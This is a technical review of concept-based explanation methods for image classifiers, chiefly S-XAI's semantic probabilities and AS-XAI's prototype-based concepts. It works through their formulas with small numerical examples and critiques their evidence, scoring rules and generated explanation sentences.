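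To explain a prediction, the Chain-of-Explanation method chooses the meaning for each channel that best fits a caption of the image. A language model then turns these meanings into a written explanation. Choosing meanings this way raised human ratings from 3.34 to 5.04 out of 6, but it can also hide errors. For example, one channel responded to sharks, blue objects, keypads and a burger. Given a photograph of a shark, the method would tend to choose "shark" even if the channel was responding to blue. The language model also receives the correct label, so it can write a sensible explanation even if the chosen meanings are wrong.

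### Vision transformers and sparse autoencoders

In a convolutional network, an activation's position corresponds to an area of the image. A vision transformer mixes information between all patches, so a patch's vector can contain information from anywhere in the image. Elisha and colleagues take the patch vectors from halfway through the network and average those that overlap a segment. This gives concept scores for whole classes, but they leave mapping where each concept occurs as an open problem.

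Another test revealed concepts one by one, starting with the most important, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. ConEx scored 51.2 on a ResNet-50 and 35.3 on a vision transformer, while MCD scored 48.2 and 33.2. The scores differed much more between networks than between methods.

Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to find concepts in transformers. They also factorise activations, but usually with many more concepts than the layer has units. The constraint is that only a few can be active at once. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses this form:

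z = ReLU(Wₑ(a − b) + c)

â = W_d z + b

Here a is a patch's activation vector, z holds the concept strengths, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The columns of W_d are the concept vectors, so z corresponds to a row of U, and W_d corresponds to the transpose of V. Training typically minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, where a larger λ makes more of the strengths zero.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and trains an autoencoder for every layer. It reports the squared reconstruction error as a fraction of the activations' squared length. For the two clusters in the zebra photograph, that fraction would be 2.5/55, or 4.5 per cent.

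A low error doesn't make the concepts easy to name. People usually name a concept by looking at the patches where it is strongest, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works only if whatever makes the concept strong is in those patches. If a concept were strong in a patch of sky because of an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture, a person looking at the patch would name the concept "sky".

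## Turning activations into a semantic probability

The concept strengths in these methods have no fixed scale. A v · g(x) of 3 may be high for one concept's vector and low for another's. In *Semantic Interpretation for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and Zhang (2022) put these strengths on a scale from 0 to 1 and called the result a semantic probability. Their framework, semantic explainable artificial intelligence (S-XAI), starts from concepts that a person chooses, as TCAV does, but finds each concept's vector by painting over part of the pictures.

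The method was demonstrated on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet images. A global average pooling step was inserted before the final layers, and the network was trained further on 25,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. It reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on test pictures. The pooling step reduces each picture to a vector of 512 activations.

### What the cats have in common

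S-XAI first looks for "common traits", meaning patterns of activation that pictures of one class share. To reduce interference from the rest of the picture, it keeps only the regions that favour the class. An algorithm called SLIC groups similar neighbouring pixels into 40 regions, or superpixels. A string of 40 zeros and ones records which regions stay, which allows about 1.1 trillion combinations. A genetic algorithm searches them as follows:

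1. It starts with 50 random strings.
2. It swaps segments between strings and flips some of the digits.
3. It runs the network on each partial picture and ranks the strings by the softmax probability of the correct class.
4. It keeps the better half, replaces the others with new strings and returns to step 2, for 50 rounds in all.

The ranking is not very useful for images that the network classifies easily. If the network already gives the whole photograph a probability of 0.999, many combinations will score about the same, and the top-ranked combination may well include background, such as carpet.

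The activations of the n selected pictures form a matrix X with n rows and p = 512 columns. Conventional PCA subtracts each column's average (one channel's average over all pictures) and reduces the 512 channels to a few components. S-XAI instead subtracts each row's average, which is one picture's average over its channels, and reduces the many pictures to a few:

X̂ᵢⱼ = Xᵢⱼ − X̄ᵢ

S = X̂X̂ᵀ / (p − 1)

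PC = XᵀU

S contains the covariances between pictures, and the columns of U are its eigenvectors, starting with the one that accounts for the most variance. Each component has 512 entries, one per channel, like a picture's activations.

Suppose two cats have activations (5, 4, 0) and (5, 1, 0) in a layer with three channels. Subtracting the row averages, 3 and 2, leaves (2, 1, −3) and (3, −1, −2). Both rows have a variance of 7, and their covariance is 5.5. The first eigenvector is therefore (0.71, 0.71), and the first component is

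0.71 × (5, 4, 0) + 0.71 × (5, 1, 0) = (7.07, 3.54, 0)

This is the average cat, (5, 2.5, 0), multiplied by √2, and it accounts for 89 per cent of the variance. Conventional PCA would have subtracted the average cat first, removing channel 1 from the analysis even though it is strongly active for both animals.

Xu and colleagues visualised the components extracted from 300 cat images by adjusting a blank image until its activations matched each component. The first component produced faces, the second produced separate parts such as eyes and noses, and the third produced fur-like patterns. When they repeated the extraction with different sets of 300 cat images, the first component's entries varied by 3.9 per cent by their measure.

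For 500 pictures of dogs, the first component accounted for nearly 50 per cent of the variance, the second for 7.32 per cent and the third for 3.53 per cent. If all n pictures had the same variance and every pair had the same correlation ρ, the first component's share would be ρ + (1 − ρ)/n. With 500 pictures, a share of 50 per cent would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 between the activations for any two pictures. Some of that correlation may have little to do with dogs, because channels that respond to almost any photograph also contribute to it.

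### Painting over the eyes

The first component mixes eyes with everything else that cats share. To isolate the eyes, Xu and colleagues used 100 photographs of cats with visible eyes and made a second version of each with the eyes covered. SLIC divided each photograph into 20 superpixels this time. A person selected the superpixels containing the eyes and a nearby one whose colour would cover them. This stage doesn't use the genetic algorithm.

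They then computed the first component separately for the original and the painted pictures and subtracted one from the other:

Δ = PC₁(original) − PC₁(painted)

The five units with the largest absolute differences, weighted by those differences, make up the "semantic space" for cats' eyes. The researchers made six such spaces, for the eyes, nose and legs of each animal.

In the three-channel example, painting over the eyes might change the activations to (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1). The first component becomes (7.07, 0.71, 0.71), so Δ is (0, 2.83, −0.71). Channel 1 cancels out because the eyes don't affect it. Channel 2 fell when the eyes disappeared, while channel 3 rose, perhaps in response to the paint.

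To draw the semantic space, Xu and colleagues set every activation to zero except the chosen five, scaled those so the largest was 30, and again adjusted a blank image to match the resulting activations. The image for cats' eyes showed several bright eyes and a blurry nose.

### The link to concept activation vectors

A principal component is a weighted sum of the data, as *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) sets out. In S-XAI, this means

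PC₁ = Σᵢ uᵢ g(xᵢ)

where uᵢ is the weight of picture i and the squared weights add up to 1. If all n weights are equal, each is 1/√n, and PC₁ is √n times the average activation vector. With 100 pictures in each set,

Δ ≈ 10 × (average of the originals − average of the painted pictures)

So Δ is approximately a difference-of-means CAV, and S-XAI keeps five of its 512 entries. Elisha and colleagues cite earlier work that found difference-of-means CAVs more robust to perturbations than an SVM's vector.

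The approximation depends on the first component lying close to the average picture. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (Kim and You, 2023) proves that this holds for data whose average has not been subtracted, as in S-XAI, if the average is long enough compared with the variation between observations. For example, if the average's squared length is 25 times the variance in the most variable direction, the bound puts the first component within about 12 degrees of the average. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the two directions almost coincide in practice. The large drop from the first component's share to the second's in the dog pictures is consistent with a dominant average.

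Even so, small differences in the weights can matter, because Δ is the difference between two similar vectors. Suppose a unit has activations of 10 and 2 for two cats, and painting over the eyes changes neither. With equal weights, the unit's entry in the first component is 8.5. If the painted set has weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the entry is 9.2, and the unit appears to respond to the eyes. Subtracting plain averages would avoid this problem. It would also avoid sign errors, which can occur because PCA doesn't determine a component's sign. Software can return one of the two components with the sign of every entry flipped, which makes their difference meaningless.

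S-XAI's choice of negative pictures is an advantage over the usual CAV method. Each painted photograph shows the same cat, in the same room and light, as its original, so differences in breed or background largely cancel. Random negatives would leave those differences in the vector. Estimating directly how a concept changes the activations requires pairs like these, but with only the concept changed. Here, the second picture in each pair lacks eyes and also contains a patch of paint.

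Keeping only five units makes the space easier to inspect, but it can change the vector's direction considerably. The cosine similarity between the shortened vector and the full one is the square root of the five units' share of the full vector's squared length. If that share is 60 per cent, the angle between the two vectors is 39 degrees. Pahde and colleagues note that the regression behind their pattern-CAV can include a constraint that favours vectors with few non-zero entries. This would simplify the vector less abruptly.

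The selection also favours units with large activations. A unit that falls from 10 to 9 ranks above one that falls from 0.5 to 0, although the second has lost its entire response. This may be reasonable for measuring the effect on a logit, since the larger change can have more influence on later layers, but it is harder to justify for finding the units most specific to eyes.

### From activation to rank

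For a new picture x, S-XAI multiplies each selected unit's activation aᵢ by its weight Δᵢ and averages the products:

A(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢΔᵢ

N is the number of selected units, normally five. Apart from the division by N, this is the familiar product v · g(x), with v set to zero outside the semantic space. With three units, activations of (2, 1, 0.5) and weights of (0.6, −0.3, 0.4) give

A = (1.2 − 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.367

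The minus sign matters because without it, A would be 0.567, and a unit that became more active when the eyes disappeared would count as evidence for eyes. Xu and colleagues define the weight as the "value of difference", which suggests keeping the sign, but they also describe the weights' proportions in terms of absolute differences.

To put A on a common scale, they computed it for 3,000 varied photographs of cats and fitted a normal curve to the results. The semantic probability is

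P(x) = [cdf(A(x)) − cdf(A_min)] / [cdf(A_max) − cdf(A_min)]

Here cdf(a) is the share of the fitted curve that lies below a, and A_min and A_max are the lowest and highest values among the reference pictures. The same photograph can have very different semantic probabilities depending on these pictures. With A = 0.367 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases:

| Reference pictures | Mean of A | Range of A | cdf(A) | P |
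|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snapshots | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.909 | 0.91 |
| Close-up portraits | 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.55 | 0.252 | 0.25 |

The cat's eyes produce a stronger activation than the eyes in most of the snapshots, but a weaker one than the eyes in most of the portraits. The photograph and the network are the same in both comparisons.

Rescaling by A_min and A_max changes P by only about 0.001 in the table, where the range extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. Multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change P, because the reference values are scaled by the same factor. The factor of 10 in Δ and the division by N therefore don't affect P either. P is approximately the picture's percentile for v · g(x) among the reference pictures.

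P is a picture's relative position in the distribution. Xu and colleagues also describe it as the probability that the concept appears in the picture, which is incorrect. If the normal curve fits, about 10 per cent of the reference pictures will have P below 0.1, even if every one of them clearly shows a cat's eyes. Five units chosen at random would also give values spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided their weighted activation was roughly normal. Estimating the probability that eyes are present would require pictures labelled for visible eyes, which the formula doesn't use.

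Xu and colleagues found that the histogram has a single peak and is close to a normal curve. It would have two peaks if A cleanly separated pictures with eyes from pictures without them and both kinds were common. The single peak could mean that few of the 3,000 cats had hidden eyes, or that A mainly tracks gradual differences, such as how large or bright the eyes are.

The ranking seems to be related to eyes. Pictures with P above 0.9 showed large, bright eyes, and those with P below 0.1 hardly showed any. Painting over the eyes in one photograph lowered its P markedly, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers had used the same kind of painting over to build the semantic space. They also used the scores to search for pictures, such as dogs with a nose score above 0.9 or cats with a leg score below 0.1. Percentiles suit this kind of search because it depends only on the order of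 the pictures. The search also takes little computation because the network has already computed the activations.

A probe might still detect eyes better than this approximate difference of means, as in the earlier two-unit example. But 100 pairs of pictures may be too few to train a much better probe on 512 units.

Xu and colleagues argue that a semantic probability is closer to reality than a softmax probability because it bypasses the final layers and the softmax function, which exaggerates confidence. Bypassing those layers also means that P does not show how the classifier weighs the five units when it chooses between "cat" and "dog". The researchers plot a picture's six semantic probabilities on a radar map, where this limitation is easy to overlook.

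### Unit 263 and the painted patches

Unit 263 was among both the five units selected for cats' eyes and the five selected for cats' noses. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because two sets of five drawn at random from 512 units would share a unit only about 5 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network has learned a relationship between eyes and noses, so its concepts may differ from human ones.

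That may be right, and a unit that responds to whole faces would behave this way. But the method could also produce the overlap by itself. Dividing a 224 × 224 pixel picture into 20 superpixels gives regions of about 2,500 pixels each, roughly the area of a 50 × 50 square. In many photographs, a region that size would include much of the face around an eye, so painting over the eyes and painting over the nose might remove some of the same fur. The preference for units with large activations could also contribute, because a very active unit has more room to change, whichever part the researchers cover.

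Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AS-XAI*, blame the manual masking. They drew S-XAI's semantic spaces for 400 cats and 400 dogs and found legs in the space for cats' eyes, eyes in the space for cats' legs, and noses in several of the dogs' spaces. They compared the spaces visually to support their own automatic method, so this isn't a neutral test. Still, large superpixels explain the mixing of eyes and legs less well, because a patch over a cat's eyes would rarely cover its legs.

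The paint itself could cause part of Δ. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) gives an example where convolutional networks misclassified a photograph after researchers masked a small part of it, no matter which part. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask instead of the remaining image. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), blacking out regions disturbed a ResNet-50 more than greying them out. Removing random 16 × 16 squares also reduced accuracy faster than removing the most salient regions first, which suggests the shape of a mask matters as well as its colour.

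S-XAI paints over the eyes with a nearby colour, which probably leaves a less noticeable patch than black or grey would, since brown paint stands out less on a brown cat. The patch is still flat, without fur or shading. Each unit's Δ therefore combines the effect of removing the eyes with the effect of adding the patch. Averaging over 100 pictures doesn't separate the two effects, because every painted picture has a patch.

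A control for this would be to paint an area of the same size on each cat's cheek or flank. If covering the eyes lowers a unit's activation by 2 and covering the cheek lowers it by 1.5, only 0.5 of the drop is specific to the eyes. The same control would help with unit 263. If painting the flank changed its activation as much, the unit would probably be responding to paint and not to a link between eyes and noses.

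### A network with 100 classes

Xu and colleagues also applied S-XAI to Mini-ImageNet, which has 600 pictures in each of 100 classes. They trained a VGG-19 on 50,000 pictures and tested it on the other 10,000, where it reached 85 per cent accuracy. The first components for birds, snakes, crabs and fish produced recognisably different pictures. The crab pictures, for example, showed shells and legs in roughly the right colour. They then built a semantic space for birds' wings by painting over the wings, and the weighted activation of 400 birds again followed a roughly normal curve.

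This shows that the procedure can work on a network with many classes, but explaining all of them would be much harder. The six spaces for cats and dogs required 600 hand-painted pictures, and three body parts for each of 100 classes would require 30,000. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that manual masking is inefficient at that scale and propose using segmentation models to find the parts automatically.

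Automatic masking wouldn't solve the problem of shared units. Filling 300 semantic spaces with five units each would require 1,500 assignments from only 512 units, so each unit would belong to about three spaces on average. Overlaps like the one at unit 263 would be unavoidable, and a high score for one concept would often raise the scores for others.

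## Finding semantic spaces automatically

Sun and colleagues' AS-XAI removes the hand painting from S-XAI. Extra layers learn which patterns recur within a class, and people name the patterns afterwards. The method is called "self-supervised" because its training uses no labels for body parts, although it does use class labels. It keeps S-XAI's row-centred PCA and semantic probability P, and multiplies P by a new importance weight.

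### Learning the parts

The design comes from TesNet, a network that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*. Sun and colleagues start with VGG-19, whose last feature map is a 7 × 7 grid, and add two convolutional layers that process one position at a time. These layers produce 128 numbers between 0 and 1 at each position. Each class also has 100 basis vectors of the same length. The resulting network, Proto-CNN, classifies an image in three steps:

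1. It computes the cosine similarity between each basis vector and each of the 49 positions, which gives one similarity map per vector.
2. It keeps the highest value on each map, so a vector scores well if its pattern occurs anywhere in the image.
3. It multiplies these scores by adjustable weights and adds them up to get the class logits.

Training cycles through three stages. The first tunes the network and the basis vectors together. The second replaces each basis vector with the most similar position vector from the training images of its class, so every basis vector corresponds to part of a real photograph. The third adjusts only the final weights.

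The first stage minimises five losses at once. One is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications. In the other four, a is a basis vector, p is the vector at one position of an image, and A_c is the matrix whose rows are the basis vectors of class c.

The aggregation loss makes each image match its own class:

L_agg = −average over images of [max cos(a, p), with a from the image's class]

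It is low when every cat photograph contains at least one position that closely resembles a cat vector. The separation loss discourages matches with other classes:

L_sep = average over images of [max cos(a, p), with a from another class]

For both, small random changes to the basis vectors keep a match from depending on their exact values. The orthogonality loss keeps the vectors within a class from duplicating each other:

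L_orth = Σ_c ‖A_c A_cᵀ − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. If a class has the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6, which appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Perpendicular vectors of length 1 give a loss of 0.

The last term measures the distance between classes:

D = (1/√2) Σ ‖A_cᵀA_c − A_dᵀA_d‖, summed over pairs of classes c and d

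This compares the spaces that the two sets of vectors span. In a layer with three channels, if the cat vectors span channels 1 and 2 and the dog vectors span channels 2 and 3, the distance is 1. If both sets span the same two channels, it is 0. With the signs that produce the effects Sun and colleagues describe, the total is

L = L_ce + L_orth + 0.8 L_agg + 0.08 L_sep − 10⁻⁷ D

where L_ce is the cross-entropy. Their published formulas and weights have different signs for the last two terms. Taken literally, these would reward images for resembling the vectors of other classes and would pull the classes' spaces together. Both are probably slips in notation.

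The sign of the class distance hardly matters because the weighted distance is so small. Two sets of 100 independent vectors in a 128-dimensional space span subspaces that share at least 72 dimensions, so the distance between cats and dogs can't exceed √28, or about 5.3. Multiplied by 10⁻⁷, this is about half a millionth, whereas the cross-entropy of a 50/50 guess between two classes is 0.69. Wang and colleagues used only ten vectors per class, few enough for the spaces of two classes to be completely separate.

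### From basis vectors to eyes and legs

Each similarity map also works as a mask. When the map is enlarged to the size of the photograph, its high values mark an irregular region, such as the area around a cat's eyes. Sun and colleagues inspected the regions and identified eyes, noses, ears and legs. They then put the masked regions from 400 photographs through the network and used row-centred PCA to extract the first component for each part.

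People no longer paint over the parts, but they still name them. Sun and colleagues don't give a rule for reducing 100 basis vectors per class to four named parts. Someone presumably chose or grouped the vectors, which could affect the results as much as the choice of superpixels did in S-XAI.

AS-XAI also appears to take the common pattern of the eye regions without subtracting anything, so it loses the advantage of S-XAI's paired photographs. Suppose the eye regions have average activations of (5, 4, 0) and the nose regions (5, 0, 4), where the first channel responds to fur. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.61 purely because of the fur. The orthogonality loss doesn't prevent this, since it applies to the basis vectors and not to the components that PCA computes later.

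The basis vectors can't be strictly orthogonal either, although Sun and colleagues describe them that way. After the second training stage, each one is a copy of a position vector whose 128 entries are all greater than 0, so the dot product of any two is positive. To be even nearly orthogonal, the 100 vectors would have to be active in almost entirely different channels, which would leave each with barely more than one of the 128 channels.

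### Rank as a measure of importance

S-XAI treats all its concepts as equally important. To weight them, Sun and colleagues use the rank of a filter's feature map, which is the number of rows that aren't combinations of other rows. They compute it by singular value decomposition, which splits the map into a sum of simple patterns, each a single column multiplied by a single row. The rank is the number of patterns needed. For an image z and a concept s, the importance is the average rank over the K filters that extract the concept:

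R(z) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(z)

The final score is PCS(z) = P(z) × R(z). The letters stand for "principal component score".

PCS can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. In a photograph of a Black-eyed Susan, the petals scored 1.2552 and the pistil 0.4715. Since P can't exceed 1, R must have been at least 1.2552 for the petals. Sun and colleagues never state the scale of R. They also plot each concept's share of the total rank, but that share can't be the R used here because it can't exceed 1.

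The product also doesn't show why the two parts differ. If R was 1.4 for both, then P was 0.90 for the petals and 0.34 for the pistil, so the petals ranked much higher among the reference images. If P was 0.6 for both, then R was 2.09 for the petals and 0.79 for the pistil, and the whole difference came from the weight.

The case for using rank relies on research into making networks smaller. In *HRank*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2020) deleted the filters whose feature maps had the lowest average rank, then retrained the rest of the network. In one 110-layer network, this removed 59 per cent of the parameters and reduced accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points. In a smaller network, deleting the highest-rank filters gave the worst accuracy of the alternatives they tried. They concluded that higher-rank maps contain more information.

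Sun and colleagues contradict themselves about this finding, writing first that a higher rank means less information and a few sentences later that a higher-rank map retains more information and has more influence on the model. Only the second statement agrees with Lin and colleagues and with the formula for PCS, so the first is presumably a mistake.

Even the correct version doesn't justify using R to measure a concept's importance. Lin and colleagues measured how useful filters were for classification overall, whereas R is supposed to measure how much eyes matter for one image. They also found that a filter's average rank hardly changes between batches of images. This stability helps when deciding which filters to delete, but it suggests that we can learn little from rank about why two photographs are classified differently.

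Rank also depends on the arrangement of the activations, not their strength. Suppose a filter responds only to eyes, and a cat's two eyes activate two cells of the filter's map. If the cat's head is level, both cells are in the same row and the rank is 1. If the cat tilts its head so that the cells are in different rows and columns, the rank is 2, and the eyes are rated twice as important. Multiplying all the activations by 1,000 wouldn't change the rank, though it could greatly change the logit. A map of random noise would almost certainly have the maximum rank, which is 7 for a 7 × 7 grid.

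### The evidence for AS-XAI

For cats and dogs, eyes had the highest rank and legs the lowest. For Black-eyed Susans and primroses, petals ranked above pistils. Sun and colleagues think this resembles human perception, but the geometry of the parts could explain the flower result. A pistil that activates a 2 × 2 block of cells can't have a rank above 2, while petals spread over the whole map can reach 7. Size doesn't explain why eyes outrank legs, since legs usually take up more of the image. But many pet photographs cut off the legs, which leaves a blank map with a rank of 0. A much better test would be to delete the filters for eyes and those for legs in turn and compare the effects on the cat logit.

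There is also some doubt about which filters produced the rankings. Sun and colleagues refer to 64 filters in VGG-19's last feature extraction layer, but that layer has 512 filters in the standard network, and the layers they added have 128 channels.

The second piece of evidence is a set of quantile plots, which compare the sorted activations for a concept with the values expected from a normal curve. R², which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was above 0.98 for all the semantic spaces. This supports fitting a normal curve when calculating P, but the threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because even a flat distribution would give an R² of about 0.95. The fit is also better than S-XAI's, which Sun and colleagues take as proof that human-defined concepts are prone to bias. But a good fit doesn't show that a concept is purer, for the same reason that the single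 peak in S-XAI's histogram didn't.

The third is an ablation, which removes one component of a method to see what it contributes. Sun and colleagues compared the full method with one version without the orthogonality loss and another without self-supervision. In the pictures they synthesised for cats' eyes, the full method produced distinct eyes, the version without the loss mixed in other parts of the face, and the version without self-supervision mixed in legs. The comparison suggests that the loss helps, but the researchers judged the pictures themselves and don't report ratings from people who didn't know which version had produced which picture.

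They also show that the full method's concepts are closer to orthogonal than those found without self-supervision. This is weak evidence that the concepts are better, because the loss directly rewards orthogonality. Concept vectors can also be nearly orthogonal without such a loss. *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations* (2023) measured vectors learned from labelled concepts and found an average angle of about 86.5 degrees between them. The paper interprets this to mean that interpretable vectors should be orthogonal, but random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too.

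Orthogonal vectors can still represent concepts that occur together. In the earlier two-unit network, the stripe and mane units are perpendicular directions, but both are active on nearly every zebra. Adding the orthogonality loss also had little effect on accuracy in the bird experiments of Wang and colleagues, improving it by at most 0.7 percentage points and reducing it from 81.6 to 80.3 per cent in a ResNet-152.

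In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues changed the shape, contrast, hue, texture, brightness and saturation of 500 photographs from each of five types of cat and dog, and measured how much the similarity to the ear, eye and leg vectors changed. Shape had the largest effect for all three parts, followed by contrast, hue and texture. This order depends on how strong each change was, and there is no obvious way to match the strength of a wavy distortion to that of a small shift in hue. The experiment measured only similarity to the basis vectors, so it doesn't show how the changes affected the class logit.

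### Which network the explanation describes

Xu and colleagues say an advantage of S-XAI is that it doesn't modify the network's structure, although they did insert a pooling step and train the network further. AS-XAI changes the network much more by adding layers, replacing the way the logits are computed and training with losses that reward part-like patterns. Someone who used it to learn why an existing VGG-19 confuses two breeds would therefore get an explanation of the modified classifier instead.

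TesNet's results show how much the altered network differs from the original. On cropped photographs of birds, Wang and colleagues raised VGG-19's accuracy from 74.7 to 81.4 per cent by adding their layers. On cars, the added layers lowered a ResNet-34's accuracy from 92.6 to 90.9 per cent. In both cases, the altered network classifies some images differently. Better accuracy may be a good reason to use it, but not to assume that the original network classified images for the same reasons.

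The training may also create the concepts that appear in the explanation. *CCAR* (2026) describes another method that assigns each class its own part of the activation space during training. In its examples, units assigned to vehicles responded to wheels and metallic textures but not to animals. The examples include only the images that activated each unit most, but they illustrate the problem. If a constraint makes units respond to recognisable parts, finding such units afterwards doesn't show that a network trained without the constraint would have them.

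Sun and colleagues don't clearly distinguish between the two networks. For one photograph of a cat, they attribute the softmax probability of 100 per cent to VGG-19 in the text but the network's interpretation to Proto-CNN in the figure caption. It matters which classifier they mean because they use this example to argue that AS-XAI corrects the classifier's overconfidence.

The objection doesn't apply if the altered network is the one people use. But each logit in that network is a weighted sum of similarity scores, so the contribution of every basis vector is known exactly and is a better measure of importance than rank. In Wang and colleagues' example of a European goldfinch, the vector for the black and yellow wing had a similarity score of 5.792 and a weight of 1.021, so it contributed 5.913 to a total of 38.137. AS-XAI uses the same kind of sum to compare classes, but scores the named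 parts with P × R instead.

### Later tests and uses

As of December 2026, web and PubMed searches for "AS-XAI" return copies of the original paper but no independent test or application from 2025 or 2026. Such searches can miss work that uses the method under another name, but the evidence for it appears to come entirely from its developers.

Suitable tests already existed when Sun and colleagues published. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) proposes two scores for networks of this type, which measure whether an explanation stays consistent across images and whether it remains stable under small perturbations. Their paper reports neither score, so we don't know how often their "eye" vectors correspond to something other than an eye.

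The question AS-XAI was designed to answer also remains open. *Easy Interpretation of Image Classification Results with Feature-level Visualization* (2026) begins with a user who wants to know how much the eyes and ears contributed to the result "Persian cat", and describes existing methods as limited in their ability to measure this directly.

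## Reading radar maps, bubble ring diagrams and generated sentences

S-XAI and AS-XAI show their scores for each photograph in a diagram and a short sentence generated from fixed rules. Their developers offer the diagram and sentence as a check on the classifier, which may assign a probability near 1 to its answer even when the picture would puzzle a person.

### How the diagrams display the scores

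S-XAI's radar map has six axes, three for a cat's eyes, nose and legs and three for a dog's. Xu and colleagues plot each semantic probability as a distance from the centre along its axis, then join the six points into a polygon. A clear front view of a cat should produce a polygon that bulges towards the cat axes.

Sun and colleagues replace the polygon with a ring of bubbles that show the PCS (the semantic probability multiplied by the rank weight) for eyes, ears, nose and legs. They don't say in the text whether the PCS sets a bubble's radius or its area, or what the colours mean.

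AS-XAI adds a similarity histogram with a bar for each class, which is meant to separate classes that share the same parts. The network gave a photograph of a Russian Blue a probability of 98 per cent. For this photograph, the bubble ring diagram indicated a cat and the histogram indicated the breed. AS-XAI computes each bar in the same way as Proto-CNN's logits, so a tall bar largely repeats the classifier's score and isn't independent support for it.

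### From scores to words

Both methods compare the predicted class with its closest rival, one body part at a time. In S-XAI, the difference for part s is

ΔPₛ = Pₛ(predicted class) − highest Pₛ among the other classes

The largest of these differences determines how the sentence begins. Below 0.2, S-XAI generates a sentence saying that the picture might show the predicted animal "but I am not sure". Just above 0.2 the sentence begins "It is probably", and above 0.5, "I am sure". Xu and colleagues set these limits "empirically" but don't report how.

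AS-XAI applies similar rules to the PCS, but also counts how many of the four parts reach certain scores. It uses "sure" if the largest difference and at least one part's score both exceed 0.5. It uses "not sure" if the largest difference is below 0.1 and three parts score below 0.2. Between these cases, it can still use "not sure" if one part scores 0.2 to 0.5, and it uses "probably" if two parts do.

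The wording for each part then depends on its score and the difference. A part with a score above 0.5 is called "vivid". A part with a difference below 0.1 is called "confusing", and larger differences give "perhaps" (from 0.1), "something like" (from 0.35) and "obviously" (from 0.5). The sentence omits a part if its score is below 0.5 and the difference is below 0.1.

One published sentence concerns a dog that the network classified correctly with a probability of 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues don't list its scores in the text, but these invented ones would produce the same wording:

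| Part | Dog score | Cat score | Difference | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | vivid, obviously a dog's |
| Eyes | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | something like a dog's |
| Ears | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | confusing |
| Legs | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | left out |

The nose has the largest difference, 0.70, so the sentence begins "I am sure it is a dog mainly because". It then lists a vivid nose that is obviously a dog's, eyes that are something like a dog's, and "confused ears". A final remark, that the dog has the higher similarity score, comes from the histogram.

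The example shows two inconsistencies. Sun and colleagues define the score that determines whether a part is called "vivid" as the maximum over all parts, which would make the eyes vivid too, so the program evidently uses each part's own score. They also list the legs among the parts that mattered more for this dog, but the generated sentence doesn't mention them.

A bigger problem is that a single part can make the sentence "sure". Suppose the network classifies a picture as a dog and S-XAI produces these scores:

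| Part | Dog score | Cat score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Eyes | 0.25 | 0.90 | −0.65 |
| Legs | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.50 |

The rules would give "I am sure it is a dog", with a vivid nose as the reason. The eyes and legs look much more like a cat's, but S-XAI would leave both out because their dog scores are below 0.5 and their differences below 0.2. Someone who read only the sentence would miss this conflict, which would be obvious on the radar map.

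Taking the largest of several differences also makes confident sentences common. If all six scores were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, at least one of the three differences would exceed 0.5 in about 33 per cent of pictures, and S-XAI would generate a sentence with the word "sure" for those pictures without any information about the animal.

For the network with 100 classes, Xu and colleagues adjust the rules to use only the predicted class's semantic probabilities. The generated sentence then no longer reflects whether another class fits the same parts equally well.

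### Cats, dogs and a blanket

Xu and colleagues chose a large Ragdoll cat for their main example because people easily mistake some large cats for dogs. The network gave "cat" a probability above 90 per cent whether the animal was seen from the front, side or back.

For the front view of a cat, S-XAI generated an explanation with the word "sure", citing vivid eyes and nose that were obviously a cat's and legs that were something like a cat's. The explanation for the side view used "probably" and cited eyes that were "perhaps" a cat's and legs that were "a little confusing". For the back view, all six semantic probabilities were low and the explanation read "It may be a cat, but I am not sure", although the network's probability for that view was 97.7 per cent.

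It is reasonable for these sentences to follow what is visible in each photograph, but the radar map for the back view mostly shows that the cat is facing away. The network may have had other good evidence that S-XAI has no axis for, such as the fur or the outline of the body.

In another photograph, which the network classified as a dog with a probability of 100 per cent, the leg scores were high for both animals. The dog's eyes and nose scored far above the cat's, so S-XAI was still "sure". Xu and colleagues conclude that the network has difficulty telling cats' legs from dogs' legs, and add that a person who saw only the legs couldn't tell either. The claim about people is plausible, but high scores on both axes don't establish the claim about the network. Each score uses only five of the 512 units, and the network could distinguish the legs with others.

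The claim that the diagrams correct overconfidence rests mainly on four pictures:

| Picture | Network's output | Correct? | Result from S-XAI or AS-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragdoll from behind | cat, 97.7% | yes | may be a cat, not sure |
| White blanket | cat, 95.6% | no | may be a cat, not sure |
| Partly visible cat | cat, 100% | yes | not sure whether cat or dog |
| Cat that resembles a carpet | cat, 98.6% | yes | legs resemble a cat's |

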